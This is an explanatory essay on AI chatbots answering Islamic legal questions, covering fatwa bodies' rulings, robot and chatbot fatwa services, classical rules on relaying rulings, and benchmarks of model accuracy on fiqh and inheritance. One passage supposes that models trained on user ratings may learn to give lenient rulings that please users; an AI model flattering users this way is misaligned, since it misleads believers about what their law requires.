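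This may be why the Cairo conference concentrated on training. Its closing statement called for muftis with both deep scholarship and advanced technological skills, according to Dar Al-Ifta's *Egypt’s Grand Mufti Announces the Recommendations of the 10th International Fatwa Conference*. The Egyptian Gazette described a study for one of the workshops that collected fatwas about AI and working examples of AI in fatwa services. On the sidelines, Emirati religious officials joined talks on using AI to deliver accurate fatwas, Sharjah24 (2025) reported. The conference coincided with the tenth anniversary of the General Secretariat for Fatwa Authorities Worldwide, a network that had brought together 111 institutions, according to Dar Al-Ifta's *Egypt’s Dar al-Ifta to Host 10th International Conference this August*.

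The nearest thing to an international ruling is the International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The academy is a council of jurists attached to the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, to which 57 states belong. Meeting in Doha in May 2025, it resolved that developing and using AI is permissible by default, on six conditions:

1. Its purpose, use, funding and results are lawful.
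2. It brings benefit and prevents harm.
3. It does not insult beliefs, religions or their symbols.
4. It protects information and preserves public and private rights.
5. It does not threaten the security of individuals, society or the state.
6. Those who use it are honest and transparent and document its use properly.

The resolution does not mention fatwas, so it neither approves nor bans AI fatwa services. Dar Al-Ifta started from the same presumption, quoting a verse in which God puts everything in the heavens and on earth at people's service, but still forbade reliance on AI for fatwas. The resolution's conditions have some bearing on chatbots, since a service that presented invented hadith as genuine would plainly breach the last one. The academy also recommended a study of whether AI should have legal personality, which would let it hold rights and duties in its own name, as a company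 does. Even if a court could then hold a machine liable, the objection that a mufti must answer to God would remain.

### Services that repeat approved answers

Pilgrims at the Grand Mosque in Mecca can put religious questions to a robot. Arab News' *Grand Mosque employs ‘guidance robot’ for fatwa inquiries* (2023) described an early model that worked in 11 languages and could connect visitors to scholars elsewhere. The government body that runs the mosque's religious affairs launched a newer robot, Manarah, in Ramadan 2025. The body's president, Abdulrahman al-Sudais, presented it as part of a wider effort to give visitors more places to ask questions, according to Al Riyadh Daily's *Religious Affairs President Launches ‘Manarah Robot’ to Answer Inquiries at Grand Mosque*. A second version followed in May, and Saudi Gazette's *New AI-powered robot enhances pilgrim experience at Grand Mosque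 in Makkah* (2025) reported that it too passes unanswered questions to muftis by video.

Gulf News' *Saudi Arabia* reports that the robot answers from a "governed database" and connects the pilgrim to a scholar by video call if the database does not contain the question. The program recognises the question, finds the stored answer and delivers it in the pilgrim's language. If scholars approve every stored answer in advance, this procedure meets most of the objections to machine fatwas, because no statement of law originates in the machine and an institution takes responsibility for each one.

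The remaining difficulty is matching each question to the right stored answer. Suppose a woman asks whether she may circle the Kaaba, a central rite of the pilgrimage, during her period. The standard answer in all four Sunni schools is that she should wait until it ends. But if her group flies home the next morning, she may be unable to wait, and a mufti would then consider other opinions. Ibn Taymiyya held that a woman who cannot wait may go ahead, and the Hanafi school counts the rite as valid, though she owes an expiation. A program that gives her the standard answer would be giving her a ruling meant for women who can wait. A scholar on the video link would ask when she was leaving, but the robot calls one only when it finds no match. Its designers could reduce the problem by storing follow-up questions along with the answers.

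Muhammadiyah's chatbot in Indonesia, ChatHPT, is a different compromise. Anwar (2026), in *Muhammadiyah Luncurkan Chat HPT, Generasi Muda Bisa Akses Putusan Tarjih*, reported its launch in Surabaya, where the organisation said it wanted to make its religious decisions easier for young people to find. The chatbot answers by referring to official Muhammadiyah documents, according to Sumiyati (2026), in *Gak Kalah Canggih! Muhammadiyah Rilis ChatHPT, Chatbot AI yang Bisa Jawab Pertanyaan*. Berita Harian adds that users may not treat the answers as official fatwas. Muhammadiyah thus takes responsibility for the documents but not for each answer. Unlike a fixed list, such a chatbot can handle questions that nobody anticipated. Its users know whose rulings they are getting, but they may read sentences that no scholar has seen.

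CSIS's *Cyber Sheikh*, an article from a Washington think tank, reports a similar argument about a government-run AI fatwa service. Supporters saw it as the natural successor to letters, radio and the internet. The comparison works for stored answers written by a scholar, but much less well for answers generated by a model. Critics replied that a computer would never understand the person asking. They also objected that a government, not a religious organisation, had built the service, and that it avoided questions about sin, violence and spirituality, which they thought mattered most for preventing radicalisation.

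This last complaint applies to any service with a fixed list of answers. A short list of uncontroversial answers keeps mistakes rare, but people with harder questions get no answer, and some of them will ask a general chatbot instead.

### The argument from access

People who would let an assistant answer the public directly can argue as follows:

1. Muslims already ask chatbots about their religion in large numbers, and warnings will not stop them.
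2. Many of them cannot get a prompt answer from a qualified scholar in a language they understand.
3. An assistant that cites identifiable sources does less harm than one that does not, because the user can check what it says.
4. It is therefore better to offer such an assistant than to leave people with general chatbots.

The Islamic assistant Ansari is a working example.

The first premise is well supported as a description of what people do, since ChatGPT receives some 31 million requests about Islam each week. But a common practice is not necessarily permissible, and Dar Al-Ifta could point out that many people also consult unqualified preachers. The premise is more persuasive when addressed to developers, because if people are going to ask, whoever builds the assistant should give them the best answer available. This does not settle whether a believer may act on that answer.

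Classical law gives some support to the argument from access. Ibn al-Qayyim recorded three opinions on whether someone who merely follows a school may give fatwas. Some jurists forbade it, some let him apply what he had learnt only to himself, and some allowed it where people needed an answer and no one capable of ijtihad was available. Ibn al-Qayyim considered the third opinion the soundest. Because that permission depends on need, it might cover a convert in a small town with no mosque, but hardly a student in Cairo who can telephone Dar Al-Ifta.

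Some people could reach a scholar but will not, because their question concerns sex, debt or a loss of faith. Without a chatbot, some of them would ask nobody. The classical duty to travel to a mufti concerned distance and did not address embarrassment. The strength of the argument for allowing machine help in these cases depends on how many such people there are, which counts of requests cannot show.

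An assistant that cites its sources gives much better answers than a general chatbot that answers from memory, but worse answers than a mufti reached by phone. Whether Muslims get better or worse answers than before will therefore depend on which of the two it mainly replaces.

The third premise also needs a qualification. When an assistant cites only verses and hadith, users can look up the quotations and confirm that they are real, but few can tell whether the ruling follows from them, since that is the work of a jurist. A reference to a school's manual is more useful to a layperson, because the manual states the ruling itself and the user only has to compare it with the assistant's answer.

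### Relaying a ruling and issuing one

Classical jurists discussed the relaying of rulings at length. Ibn al-Salah, whose conditions for muftis Dar Al-Ifta still uses, ranked muftis by ability. The lowest rank knows and understands a school's rulings but is weak on the evidence for them. Such a mufti may pass on what the school's texts state. He may extend a stated ruling to a new case only if he can see without much thought that it doesn't differ in any relevant way from the case the ruling covers. Otherwise he must decline to answer.

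Some Shafi'i jurists objected that a person who merely follows a school may not give fatwas. Ibn al-Salah took them to mean that such a follower must not present the ruling as his own. He should say "the school of al-Shafi'i is such and such". Although people call him a mufti, he is standing in for the muftis whose views he conveys. Al-Qaffal al-Marwazi, a leading Shafi'i who died in 1026, reportedly asked a questioner whether he wanted al-Shafi'i's view or al-Qaffal's own.

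The Hanafi jurist Ibn al-Humam, who died in 1457, wrote that only someone capable of ijtihad is a mufti, and that the fatwas of his own time were really reports of what earlier muftis had held. The person reporting needed either a chain of transmission back to the jurist or a well-known book in wide circulation, which is hard to falsify because its readers would notice.

Modern scholars still use similar ranks. Omran and colleagues cite six levels set out by the Syrian jurist Wahba al-Zuhayli, who died in 2015. He places a "jurist of fatwa" just above the ordinary follower. This jurist applies the school's rulings without fully mastering its reasoning.

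The classical figure who most resembles a chatbot has even less training. Ibn al-Salah, followed by al-Nawawi, asked what should happen if a town has no mufti, only a person who has memorised a book or two of the school's law. A layperson may take a ruling from him if four conditions hold:

1. The layperson has no way to reach a mufti elsewhere.
2. The exact question appears in a book with a reliable text.
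3. The go-between is someone whose reports people can accept.
4. He passes on the ruling as the book states it and does not extend it by analogy, even if the analogy seems obvious to him.

The fourth condition exists because a poorly trained person may see a perfect match where there is none. When all four conditions hold, the layperson is following the founder of the school, and the go-between only relays the founder's ruling.

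This is the best classical support for letting machines relay rulings, but its conditions are strict. The first excludes most people who own a phone. Testing can help show whether the book contains the ruling (the second condition) and whether the model adds anything to it (the fourth).

The third is harder, because jurists who discussed accepting a person's report had honesty in mind as well as accuracy. Still, Muslims rely on clocks for prayer times and phone compasses for the direction of Mecca without asking whether the devices are honest. For quoting a text, a record of accuracy may be enough, but a model that sometimes quotes correctly and sometimes invents page numbers has no such record.

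### Three requests

A user might ask for the Shafi'i ruling on a man who touches his wife after washing for prayer. In that school, direct skin contact between a man and a woman who are not close relatives breaks ablution, even if they are married. A model that quotes this rule from a standard manual and names the school is relaying a ruling in Ibn al-Salah's sense.

Even so, someone has had to weigh the opinions. Al-Shafi'i left two views on whether the person who is touched also loses ablution, and al-Nawawi marked the stricter one, that both people do, as the stronger. A model that quotes al-Nawawi's manual repeats his judgement along with the rule. A model that presents the weaker view from an older text as the school's position misreports the school, even though the quotation is genuine.

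**Choosing between two schools.** A Shafi'i pilgrim from Malaysia is about to circle the Kaaba in a dense crowd, where he can hardly avoid brushing against women. Most jurists require ablution for this rite. He has heard that touch does not break ablution in the Hanafi school, and he asks which school to follow.

Even if a model reports both rulings accurately, he can end up circling the Kaaba with an ablution that neither school accepts. When he washed, he may have wiped only a few hairs of his head. That is enough for the Shafi'i school, but the Hanafi school requires a quarter of the head. Once he has touched a woman, his ablution is invalid in the Shafi'i school because of the touch and in the Hanafi school because he wiped too little. Many later jurists forbid combining the schools' rulings in this way. A mufti would have prevented the problem by asking how he washed.

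Al-Nawawi listed five opinions on what a layperson should do when two muftis disagree, and he leaned towards letting the person follow either. On that view, an assistant could set out both rulings with their conditions and leave the choice to the pilgrim. It would still be relaying rulings, but if it recommended the Hanafi one, it would be giving advice that someone ought to be accountable for.

Al-Nawawi also forbade muftis to seek out lenient rulings to please people they favour. Developers train chatbots partly on users' ratings of their replies, and users may well prefer lenient answers, so a model could learn to give lenient rulings that please users even if nobody intended it.

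A user asks about a new financial product that pays a yearly return to people who lock up their cryptocurrency. No classical manual mentions it, and the ruling depends on what kind of contract it is. If the user is in effect lending coins for a guaranteed return, the return is interest, which Islamic law forbids. If the payment is for helping to run the network, it may be a wage or a share in a partnership.

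An assistant can relay only what present-day jurists have decided. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy, for example, has a resolution on smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. But deciding that a particular product falls under that resolution means drawing an analogy, which Ibn al-Salah did not allow the man with one or two books to do. Omran and colleagues note that recent tests found models weak at identifying the reason behind a ruling and at reasoning by analogy from it. An assistant that only relays rulings would have to refer the user to a scholar. The scholar could still use AI, and Meerangani and colleagues name financial derivatives among the subjects where it could help with preliminary research.

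### Who fits the ruling to the case

Opponents of machine fatwas can reply that selecting a ruling and fitting it to a person is the mufti's work, so an assistant that does this is acting as a mufti, whatever it is called. Omran and colleagues cite two classical authorities who support this view. Al-Subki, a Shafi'i jurist who died in 1355, distinguished the theorist, who analyses the law, from the mufti, who gives practical rulings that take account of context. Al-Nawawi, citing the eleventh-century jurist al-Juwayni, held that even a skilled scholar of legal theory may not give fatwas without practical experience, because he may misunderstand what happened. By the same reasoning, command of the texts would hardly qualify a program to give them.

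The reply is persuasive even when the assistant speaks only in general terms. Someone who types "does a divorce count if the husband was angry?" is probably asking about a real marriage. If the assistant answers that a given school counts the divorce unless the husband was too angry to know what he was saying, the user will decide alone whether he was that angry. The assistant has only relayed a rule, but the user comes away with what is in effect a ruling on a marriage, and nobody competent has looked at the facts.

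But al-Subki's distinction also supports allowing machine help. If stating the law in general is the theorist's work, an assistant that only states the law is not doing the mufti's work. Believers also routinely apply rules to their own lives. A person who knows that touch breaks ablution can tell without a mufti whether he has touched someone. In Yazdi's manual of Twelver law, a layperson follows the jurist on what the law is, but not on plain matters of fact. If the jurist thinks that the liquid in a glass is wine, his opinion does not bind a believer who is unsure what it is.

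So the distinction is still valid, but it is a matter of degree. It is strongest when the ruling depends on few facts and the user knows which ones matter, as with the ablution rule. It fails when the outcome depends on facts the user would not think to mention, as with the pilgrim's way of washing or the history behind a divorce. Introducing an answer with "the Hanafi school holds" does not change which kind of question the user has asked.

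An assistant that may only relay rulings therefore has to recognise when relaying is not enough. The Saudi robot simply checks whether the question is in its database, and the case of the woman with the early flight shows how that check can fail. In the Malaysian proposal, a scholar decides. An assistant that answers the public directly has to decide for itself thousands of times a day, usually without a scholar checking.

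### Where facts could change the verdict

No experiment can show whether God requires a ruling to come from an answerable human being. But each position also relies on claims about what models do, and researchers can test these:

1. **Do models state the law correctly?** A mufti who checks everything can put up with a fairly high error rate, while a layperson who acts on the answer cannot. Inheritance allows the cleanest test, because within a school the shares usually have one correct value.
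2. **Do the cited texts exist, and do they support the answer?** The case for direct answers collapses if they often do not, and a mufti's research assistant that invents sources costs more time than it saves.
3. **Whose school does a model follow when the user names none?** Relaying requires attribution. A model that silently prefers one school is choosing for the user.
4. **Does a model notice when it should not answer?** It would have to catch false assumptions, ask for missing facts and send some people to a scholar.
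5. **Does searching authentic texts cure these faults?** Defenders of a citing assistant assume that it largely does. If it cures invented quotations but not poor judgement about which ruling applies, the evidence would favour keeping a scholar involved.

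## How often models state Islamic law correctly

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model for much of 2024 and 2025. Estimates of its knowledge of Islamic law vary widely. Atif and colleagues found 46% of its answers fully correct in English and 28% in Arabic. The model chose the right option for 78.5% of the Arabic multiple-choice questions in *IslamicMMLU* (Abdelaal, Al Haffar and colleagues, 2026). Both teams tested it on rulings from the same four Sunni schools, mainly on worship and family life. Much of the gap probably comes from differences in what the tests required for a correct answer.

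### What the three main tests contain

FiqhQA, a test by Atif and colleagues, has 120 questions on worship, marriage and divorce. Each question has four reference answers in both Arabic and English, which makes 960 question-answer pairs. The researchers told the model which school to follow, and it wrote a short ruling. They scored an answer 3 if it was correct and complete, 2 if partly right and 1 if wrong. They tested six models in 2025, all of which are now old.

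Elmahjub and colleagues built a harder test, IslamicLegalBench. A professor of Islamic law read 38 legal books, written between the eighth century and the present, and drew 271 questions and answers from them. The team turned these into 718 items of 13 kinds, all in English. The books come from the six main schools and from the Zahiri school, a literalist tradition that survives mostly in its writings. The team left out books that deal only with ritual and preferred ones rarely discussed online, so that models could not repeat memorised passages. Most questions therefore concern contracts, property, family law and crime. Nine models, eight from 2025, answered without access to search.

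IslamicMMLU is by far the largest of these benchmarks, with 10,013 multiple-choice questions in Arabic: 2,013 on the Qur'an, 4,000 on hadith and 4,000 on fiqh. Of the fiqh questions, 800 have no wrong option and only show which school a model prefers. The other 3,200 measure accuracy on the law, and all of them come from one twentieth-century reference work, Abd al-Rahman al-Jaziri's *Jurisprudence According to the Four Schools*. Abdelaal and colleagues tested 26 models between December 2025 and March 2026.

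| Test | What the model has to do | Language | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atif and colleagues | Write a ruling for a named school | Arabic and English | GPT-4o: 46% fully correct in English, 28% in Arabic |
| Elmahjub and colleagues | Answer questions about named law books | English | GPT-5: 67.65% |
| Abdelaal and colleagues | Choose one of four options | Arabic | Gemini 3 Flash: 93.8% overall, 89.1% on fiqh |

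Gemini 3 Flash scored 99.3% on the Qur'an, 93.0% on hadith and 89.1% on fiqh, for an average of 93.8%. Only the fiqh score is relevant to someone asking about a ruling.

### Choosing an answer and producing one

One question in IslamicMMLU asks for the Shafi'i position on praying the five daily prayers in congregation. The correct answer is that this is a communal obligation, meaning that if enough people do it, the rest are excused. The wrong options include the Maliki view, that it is recommended, and the Hanbali view, that every individual must do it. A model may be able to pick the correct ruling from these options without being able to produce it on its own, as it must when a chatbot user asks the question.

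Guessing also raises the score. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses blindly among four options on the rest. Its score will be

score = k + (1 − k) / 4, so k = (score − 0.25) / 0.75

On this assumption, Gemini 3 Flash's score of 89.1% on fiqh means that it answered about 85% of the questions correctly without guessing. The same correction lowers GPT-4o's score from 78.5% to 71%, and that of GPT-3.5, a model from the early days of ChatGPT, from 45.2% to 27%. The true shares are probably lower still, because a model that can rule out one or two options is more likely to guess correctly than one choosing at random.

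Models that took both 2026 tests scored much higher on the multiple-choice fiqh questions in IslamicMMLU than on IslamicLegalBench. GPT-5 scored 83.5% on the first and 67.65% on the second, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.9% and 65.63%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 85.5% and 62.79%. The tests use different books as well as different formats, so format may not be the only reason for the gaps.

*IslamicTurathBench* (Gaben, Sbahi and colleagues, 2026) tests models on multiple-choice and open questions written from the same 35 works of Islamic scholarship. All ten systems scored lower on the open questions, which they had to answer from memory, by 15 to 37 points. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 94.6% to 79.6%, and GPT-5.1 from 85.2% to 68.4%. Weaker models lost more, and ALLaM-2-7B, a small Saudi model, fell from 70.9% to 33.8%. The two formats used different questions, and fiqh was only one of the seven fields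 covered.

The score a developer advertises may be higher than the model's accuracy when it writes its own answers. *Jais 2* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models, reports a score of 80.71% for the 70-billion-parameter version on a set of general Islamic knowledge questions. Gaben and colleagues found that the same model scored 80.0% on their multiple-choice questions but only 53.8% when it had to write the answers.

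The question format may also explain part of the range in GPT-4o's scores. Atif and colleagues rated 28% of its Arabic answers fully correct and another 53% partly correct. The total of 81% is close to its 78.5% on IslamicMMLU. A partly correct answer is often enough to pick the right option on a multiple-choice test, but a person who follows it may still perform a rite incorrectly.

Gaben and colleagues gave 148 of their questions to three professors of Islamic studies, who were not allowed to consult books. On the open questions, the professors averaged 74.8%, Gemini 3 Pro scored 77.1% and GPT-5.1 scored 66.7%. The best model roughly matched scholars working from memory. But the professors answered questions from all seven fields, including some outside their specialism, and a mufti would look up a difficult question.

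### What an average of 67.65% contains

Elmahjub and colleagues calculated GPT-5's score by taking its percentage on each of the 13 tasks and averaging the percentages equally:

(91.84 + 83.33 + 81.63 + … + 70.59) / 13 = 67.65

However, one task has 267 questions and another has only five, so converting the percentages back into numbers of correct answers gives a different result.

| What the question asks for | Questions | GPT-5 correct | Share |
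|---|---|---|---|
| School, author or period of a book (three tasks) | 146 | 125 | 86% |
| Whether a named book discusses a concept | 267 | 250 | 94% |
| Whether an author mentions another jurist's view, and whose | 83 | 39 | 47% |
| The wording of a legal maxim or article | 13 | 8 | 62% |
| The conditions for a valid act or contract | 34 | 16 | 47% |
| How two similar rules differ | 21 | 12 | 57% |
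| The effect of articles in a legal code | 57 | 33 | 58% |
| The reason behind a ruling | 63 | 49 | 78% |
| How a rule applies to new facts | 12 | 6 | 50% |
| How jurists or schools compare | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Which maxim covers a case | 17 | 12 | 71% |
| **All** | **718** | **553** | **77%** |

GPT-5 answered 77% of all questions correctly, nearly ten points above its headline score. The headline score weights 13 question categories equally, so each of the five comparison questions is worth 100 / (13 × 5) = 1.54 points, while each of the 267 questions about a book's contents is worth 0.03. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 2.02 points, and two more wrong answers on the comparison questions would have put it behind.

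The weighting also affects a finding about prompts. Elmahjub and colleagues ran the test twice, once with the question alone and once with a few worked examples before it. The examples raised GPT-5's score by 2.23 points. But with them, GPT-5 answered three of the five comparison questions correctly instead of one, which alone added 3.08 points, and its average over the other twelve tasks fell by about one point.

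Counting by question is also flawed, because more than a third of the items ask whether a named book discusses a concept, for example whether al-Quduri's Hanafi manual deals with a buyer's right to return defective goods. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that came last overall with 30.96%, got 97.75% of these right when given worked examples, more than GPT-5. Most of the correct answers are probably "yes", since the questions were drawn from what the books contain, so a model that nearly always answers "yes" would do very well. Counting by question would raise Llama's score from 31% to 51%, even though it does poorly on the law itself.

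Without those 267 items, GPT-5 answered 303 of 451 questions correctly, or 67%, and Llama answered 24% correctly. Removing the other questions about books and their authors leaves 222, of which GPT-5 answered 139 correctly, or 63%. This is the best estimate of how well it knew the law itself. The test used books chosen partly because they are obscure online, so GPT-5 would probably do better on the rules of prayer.

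### Exact lists and broad reasons

The Islamic law expert on the team rated explaining the reason behind a ruling as harder than listing its conditions, but GPT-5 did better at explaining reasons. In the table, it correctly answered 72% of the questions in the four tasks the expert rated most difficult, but only 54% of those in the middle level, which require conditions, distinctions and articles of a code.

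Elmahjub and colleagues attribute this to how the models learn. A model can reconstruct a reason from general knowledge of Islamic law, because the same few concerns, such as avoiding interest and excessive uncertainty, recur throughout commercial law. But a list of conditions has to match a particular text, which the model may have seen rarely or never.

Models probably also score lower on lists because every item has to be right. If a model has an 88% chance of recalling each of six conditions, and the chances are independent, it will produce the whole list correctly only 46% of the time (0.88⁶). GPT-5 scored 47% on lists of conditions, so it could know most individual conditions and still get more than half the lists wrong. The marking scheme also makes lists harder, because a long explanation of a reason earns full marks if it includes the essential points, while an extra item in a list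 can count as an invention.

A model may explain well why a rule exists but misstate what a person must do to comply with it. For many questions about worship, the user needs to know what to do. Someone who asks what makes ablution valid, for example, needs to know every condition.

Elmahjub and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example that is weaker than it looks. They asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Abu Hanifa's conditions for a salam contract, in which a buyer pays in full now for goods to be delivered later. The reference answer, based on al-Quduri's manual, lists six conditions: the type, variety, description and quantity of the goods, the delivery date and the amount of the price. Claude added that the goods must be available and that the contract must specify the place of delivery. The researchers classed both additions as fabrications.

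Yet both conditions are real Hanafi requirements. The *Hidaya*, a twelfth-century work by al-Marghinani that builds on al-Quduri's manual, attributes seven conditions to Abu Hanifa. The seventh is naming the place of delivery when the goods are costly to transport. The *Hidaya* also requires the goods to be obtainable from the time of the contract until delivery. Claude's answer was loosely worded and did not match the reference list, but it was sound advice for a Hanafi merchant. One question out of 718 doesn't discredit the test, but it does suggest that some of the errors counted against models are gaps in the answer key.

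### The gap between Arabic and English

Every model Atif and colleagues tested did worse in Arabic, even though most of the classical law is in that language.

| Model | Fully correct, English | Fully correct, Arabic | Wrong, English | Wrong, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46% | 28% | 17% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 26% | 16% | 23% |
| Fanar | 37% | 28% | 26% | 24% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 24% | 6% | 38% | 58% |
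| ALLaM 7B | 24% | 9% | 40% | 46% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 15% | 7% | 39% | 47% |

Atif and colleagues attribute the gap to models being trained mostly on English text. Among the stronger models, the problem seems milder than the drop from 46% to 28% implies. GPT-4o's share of completely wrong answers hardly rose, and most of the answers that were no longer fully correct were still partly correct. Fanar, an Arabic-English model developed in Qatar, gave slightly fewer wrong answers in Arabic than in English. But wrong answers from Gemma, a small multilingual model, rose from 38% to 58%.

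Some of the gap may also come from the grading. Two human graders agreed less about the Arabic answers than about the English ones. Their Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.69 in Arabic and 0.82 in English. GPT-4o may also have had an advantage in English because it had translated the reference answers, but this cannot be the main explanation, since models from other companies showed similar gaps.

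None of the newer tests repeats the comparison between Arabic and English. Abdelaal and colleagues and Gaben and colleagues used only Arabic, and Elmahjub and colleagues used only English. Gemini 3 Flash scored 89.1% on Arabic fiqh questions. This shows that a recent model can handle legal Arabic well, at least on multiple-choice questions, but not whether it would do better in English. There is also no evidence here about Indonesian, Urdu, Bengali or Turkish, the languages in which hundreds of millions of Muslims would naturally ask such questions.

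### Who marks the answers

A simple program can mark multiple-choice answers, but written answers have to be read. Paying scholars to read thousands of them is expensive, so researchers usually have another language model compare each one with a reference answer.

GPT-4o graded the answers in Atif and colleagues' test. It had also drafted the questions and reference answers from the encyclopedia's text and translated them into English, and it was among the models tested, coming first in English and tying for first in Arabic. People who knew Arabic checked the drafts and translations, but a model may still favour answers phrased the way it would phrase them. The team compared GPT-4o's marks with human graders' marks on a tenth of the answers and found agreement of 0.77 in English and 0.68 in Arabic, close to the agreement between the humans. When the team tried Claude 3.5 Haiku as a judge,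 agreement was only 0.46 in Arabic, so the choice of judge can make a large difference to the results.

Legal vocabulary is a particular difficulty. For Hanafis, *wajib* is a duty ranking just below *fard*, the strictest obligation, while other schools generally treat the two words as synonyms. Atif and colleagues did not explain this to the judge, so it could pass an answer that confused the two in Hanafi law, where the distinction affects what a worshipper must do after leaving something out. The researchers also acknowledge that an answer could lose marks for adding relevant information, as human muftis often do.

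Elmahjub and colleagues used a different OpenAI model, o3, as their judge. Two experts in Islamic law independently marked 140 of the answers without seeing o3's marks. The experts agreed with each other at 0.73 on a similar scale, and the team reports overall agreement of 0.816 when o3's marks are included. That level of agreement is high enough to distinguish GPT-5 from Llama 3.1 8B, but not to treat a two-point difference between GPT-5 and Claude as meaningful.

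Gaben and colleagues took more precautions. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash marked each written answer separately, and a third model decided the mark if theirs differed by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which happened with 18.4% of the answers. Before the final run, the team's experts also rechecked 462 questions that had produced suspicious results, such as low marks for both of the strongest models. They corrected 112, including 58 of the 772 open questions (7.5%) but only 25 of the 2,276 multiple-choice questions (1.1%). Good reference answers to open questions are evidently harder to write. Some wrong reference answers may remain, because one that matched the strongest models' answers would not have looked suspicious.

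The professors' scores on questions about a supplied passage also raise doubts about the marking. Gaben and colleagues found that the professors scored 63.2% on these questions and GPT-5.1 scored 91.7%. Professors of Islamic studies can surely understand a passage in their own subject, so they may have written brief answers while the models covered every point in the reference answer. If so, the judges rewarded thoroughness as well as understanding, and models' scores on written questions without a passage may be inflated too.

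IslamicMMLU avoids the problem of judging, but it has a related one: OpenAI models extracted the rulings from al-Jaziri's book and wrote the questions. A professor of comparative jurisprudence at al-Azhar, the leading Sunni university in Cairo, reviewed 213 of them. He approved 207, asked for minor changes to three and rejected three for factual errors, two of which attributed a ruling to the wrong school. At that rate, about 45 of the 3,200 fiqh questions would be faulty and a perfect model would score a little under 99%, so faulty questions explain only a small part of Gemini 3 Flash's 10.9% error rate. OpenAI's models also gained no obvious advantage, since Google's took the top three places overall.

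### Knowing one school well

An average over four schools can hide mistakes about any one of them. In *LLMs and Islamic Fiqh*, Alharbi, Almarwani and Aloufi examine how two language models widely used in Arabic answer questions about the law of the Maliki school, and whether rewording the prompt makes the answers more faithful to that school. They assume that general Islamic knowledge is not enough to answer questions about one school's law.

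According to a well-known hadith, someone who forgets he is fasting and eats should complete the fast, because God fed him. Most jurists conclude that the day still counts, but the Malikis hold that in Ramadan the person must finish the day and also make it up later. A model that reasons sensibly from the hadith will therefore give a Maliki the wrong answer. Better prompting might help if the model has learnt the Maliki rule but tends to give the majority's, though it cannot supply a rule the model never learnt.

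Abdelaal and colleagues similarly found that models sometimes chose another school's ruling even when the question named a school. They report that the best score on questions about where the schools agree or differ was 76.7%, lower than the best score on any other question type. An assistant that sets out several schools' views side by side, as many people recommend, would be attempting one of the tasks that models perform worst on.

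A model's fluency is a poor guide to how correctly it states Islamic law. *AI and Authenticity in Islamic Research* (2026) rates six chatbots from 1 to 5 on several qualities. ChatGPT scored highest for fluency, at 4.7, but Gemini and Claude were more consistent on questions of fiqh.

### Newer models and everyday questions

The published scores only cover models up to around the beginning of 2026, such as Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. *IslamicMMLU Leaderboard* (Magdy, March 2026) introduced a public ranking that started with the same 26 models and lets anyone add more. Stronger models have appeared since and are likely to score higher. Among OpenAI's models, accuracy on the fiqh questions rose from 45.2% for GPT-3.5 to 67.4% for GPT-4, 78.5% for GPT-4o, 83.5% for GPT-5 and 85.9% for GPT-5.2.

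Newer models have not always scored higher, though. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 72.7% on fiqh, below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 81.1%, although it did better on the Qur'an and hadith. The test limited replies to ten tokens and marked anything other than a single letter wrong. A model could therefore lose marks for explaining that the schools differ, but Abdelaal and colleagues attribute Opus 4.5's low score to difficulty with comparing schools.

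Higher test scores would also not show how often chatbots mislead their users. The researchers chose questions to cover a book or a range of skills, while the public mostly asks about a much smaller set of matters. Many of those are simple and appear on thousands of websites, so the error rate in ordinary use may be lower than in the tests. But users also leave out facts, combine several questions and describe their own circumstances, which does not happen in exam questions. *Fanar-Sadiq* (2026), a paper on an Islamic question-answering system, comes somewhat closer to ordinary use with 2,000 fatwa-style questions in Arabic on jurisprudence and finance. Even there, each question has a fixed reference answer, whereas a mufti might first have to ask what happened.

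Researchers who want a figure for the latest models could start with the IslamicMMLU ranking, but a written test would be more informative. Elmahjub and colleagues have released a fifth of theirs, about 144 questions, and kept the rest private so that developers cannot train on them. If a model answered two thirds of the released questions correctly, the margin of error would be nearly eight percentage points either way. That is small enough to detect a large improvement over GPT-5 but too large to rank the leading models.

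## Inheritance shares, where answers can be checked exactly

Inheritance questions avoid most of the difficulties of marking written answers, because a grader can check the shares by arithmetic. They are also common. *Fanar-Sadiq* reports that 17.4% of 705 real user queries asked for an inheritance calculation.

### From a family to a set of shares

An estate first pays for the funeral, then the debts, then any bequests, which may take up to a third of what remains. The heirs divide the rest. Under Sunni law the calculation has five steps:

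1. List the surviving relatives.
2. Remove anyone whom a closer relative blocks. A son, for example, blocks the dead person's brothers.
3. Give the remaining heirs their fixed shares, which depend on who else survives. Some heirs, such as sons, have no fixed share and take what is left over.
4. Adjust if necessary. If the fixed shares add up to more than the estate, scale them all down in proportion (*'awl*). If they add up to less and nobody is entitled to the remainder, return it to the fixed-share heirs (*radd*), normally leaving out a husband or wife.
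5. Divide each group's share among its members.

Dividing an inheritance is closer to computation than any other part of Islamic law. Each step uses the result of the one before, so an early mistake usually makes every later step wrong.

Suppose a man dies leaving a wife, two daughters, a father, a mother and 432,000 dollars after debts. Nobody blocks anybody. Because he had children, his wife's fixed share is an eighth and each parent's is a sixth. The daughters together have two thirds. The total is

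1/8 + 2/3 + 1/6 + 1/6 = 3/24 + 16/24 + 4/24 + 4/24 = 27/24

Sunni jurists keep the numerators and replace 24 with 27, so the wife gets 3/27, or a ninth. Ja'fari jurists reject this scaling and instead give the wife and parents their full shares, leaving the daughters the remaining 13/24.

| Heir | Fixed share | Sunni result | Ja'fari result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wife | 1/8 | 1/9 = $48,000 | 1/8 = $54,000 |
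| Two daughters together | 2/3 | 16/27 = $256,000 | 13/24 = $234,000 |
| Father | 1/6 | 4/27 = $64,000 | 1/6 = $72,000 |
| Mother | 1/6 | 4/27 = $64,000 | 1/6 = $72,000 |
| Total | 27/24 | $432,000 | $432,000 |

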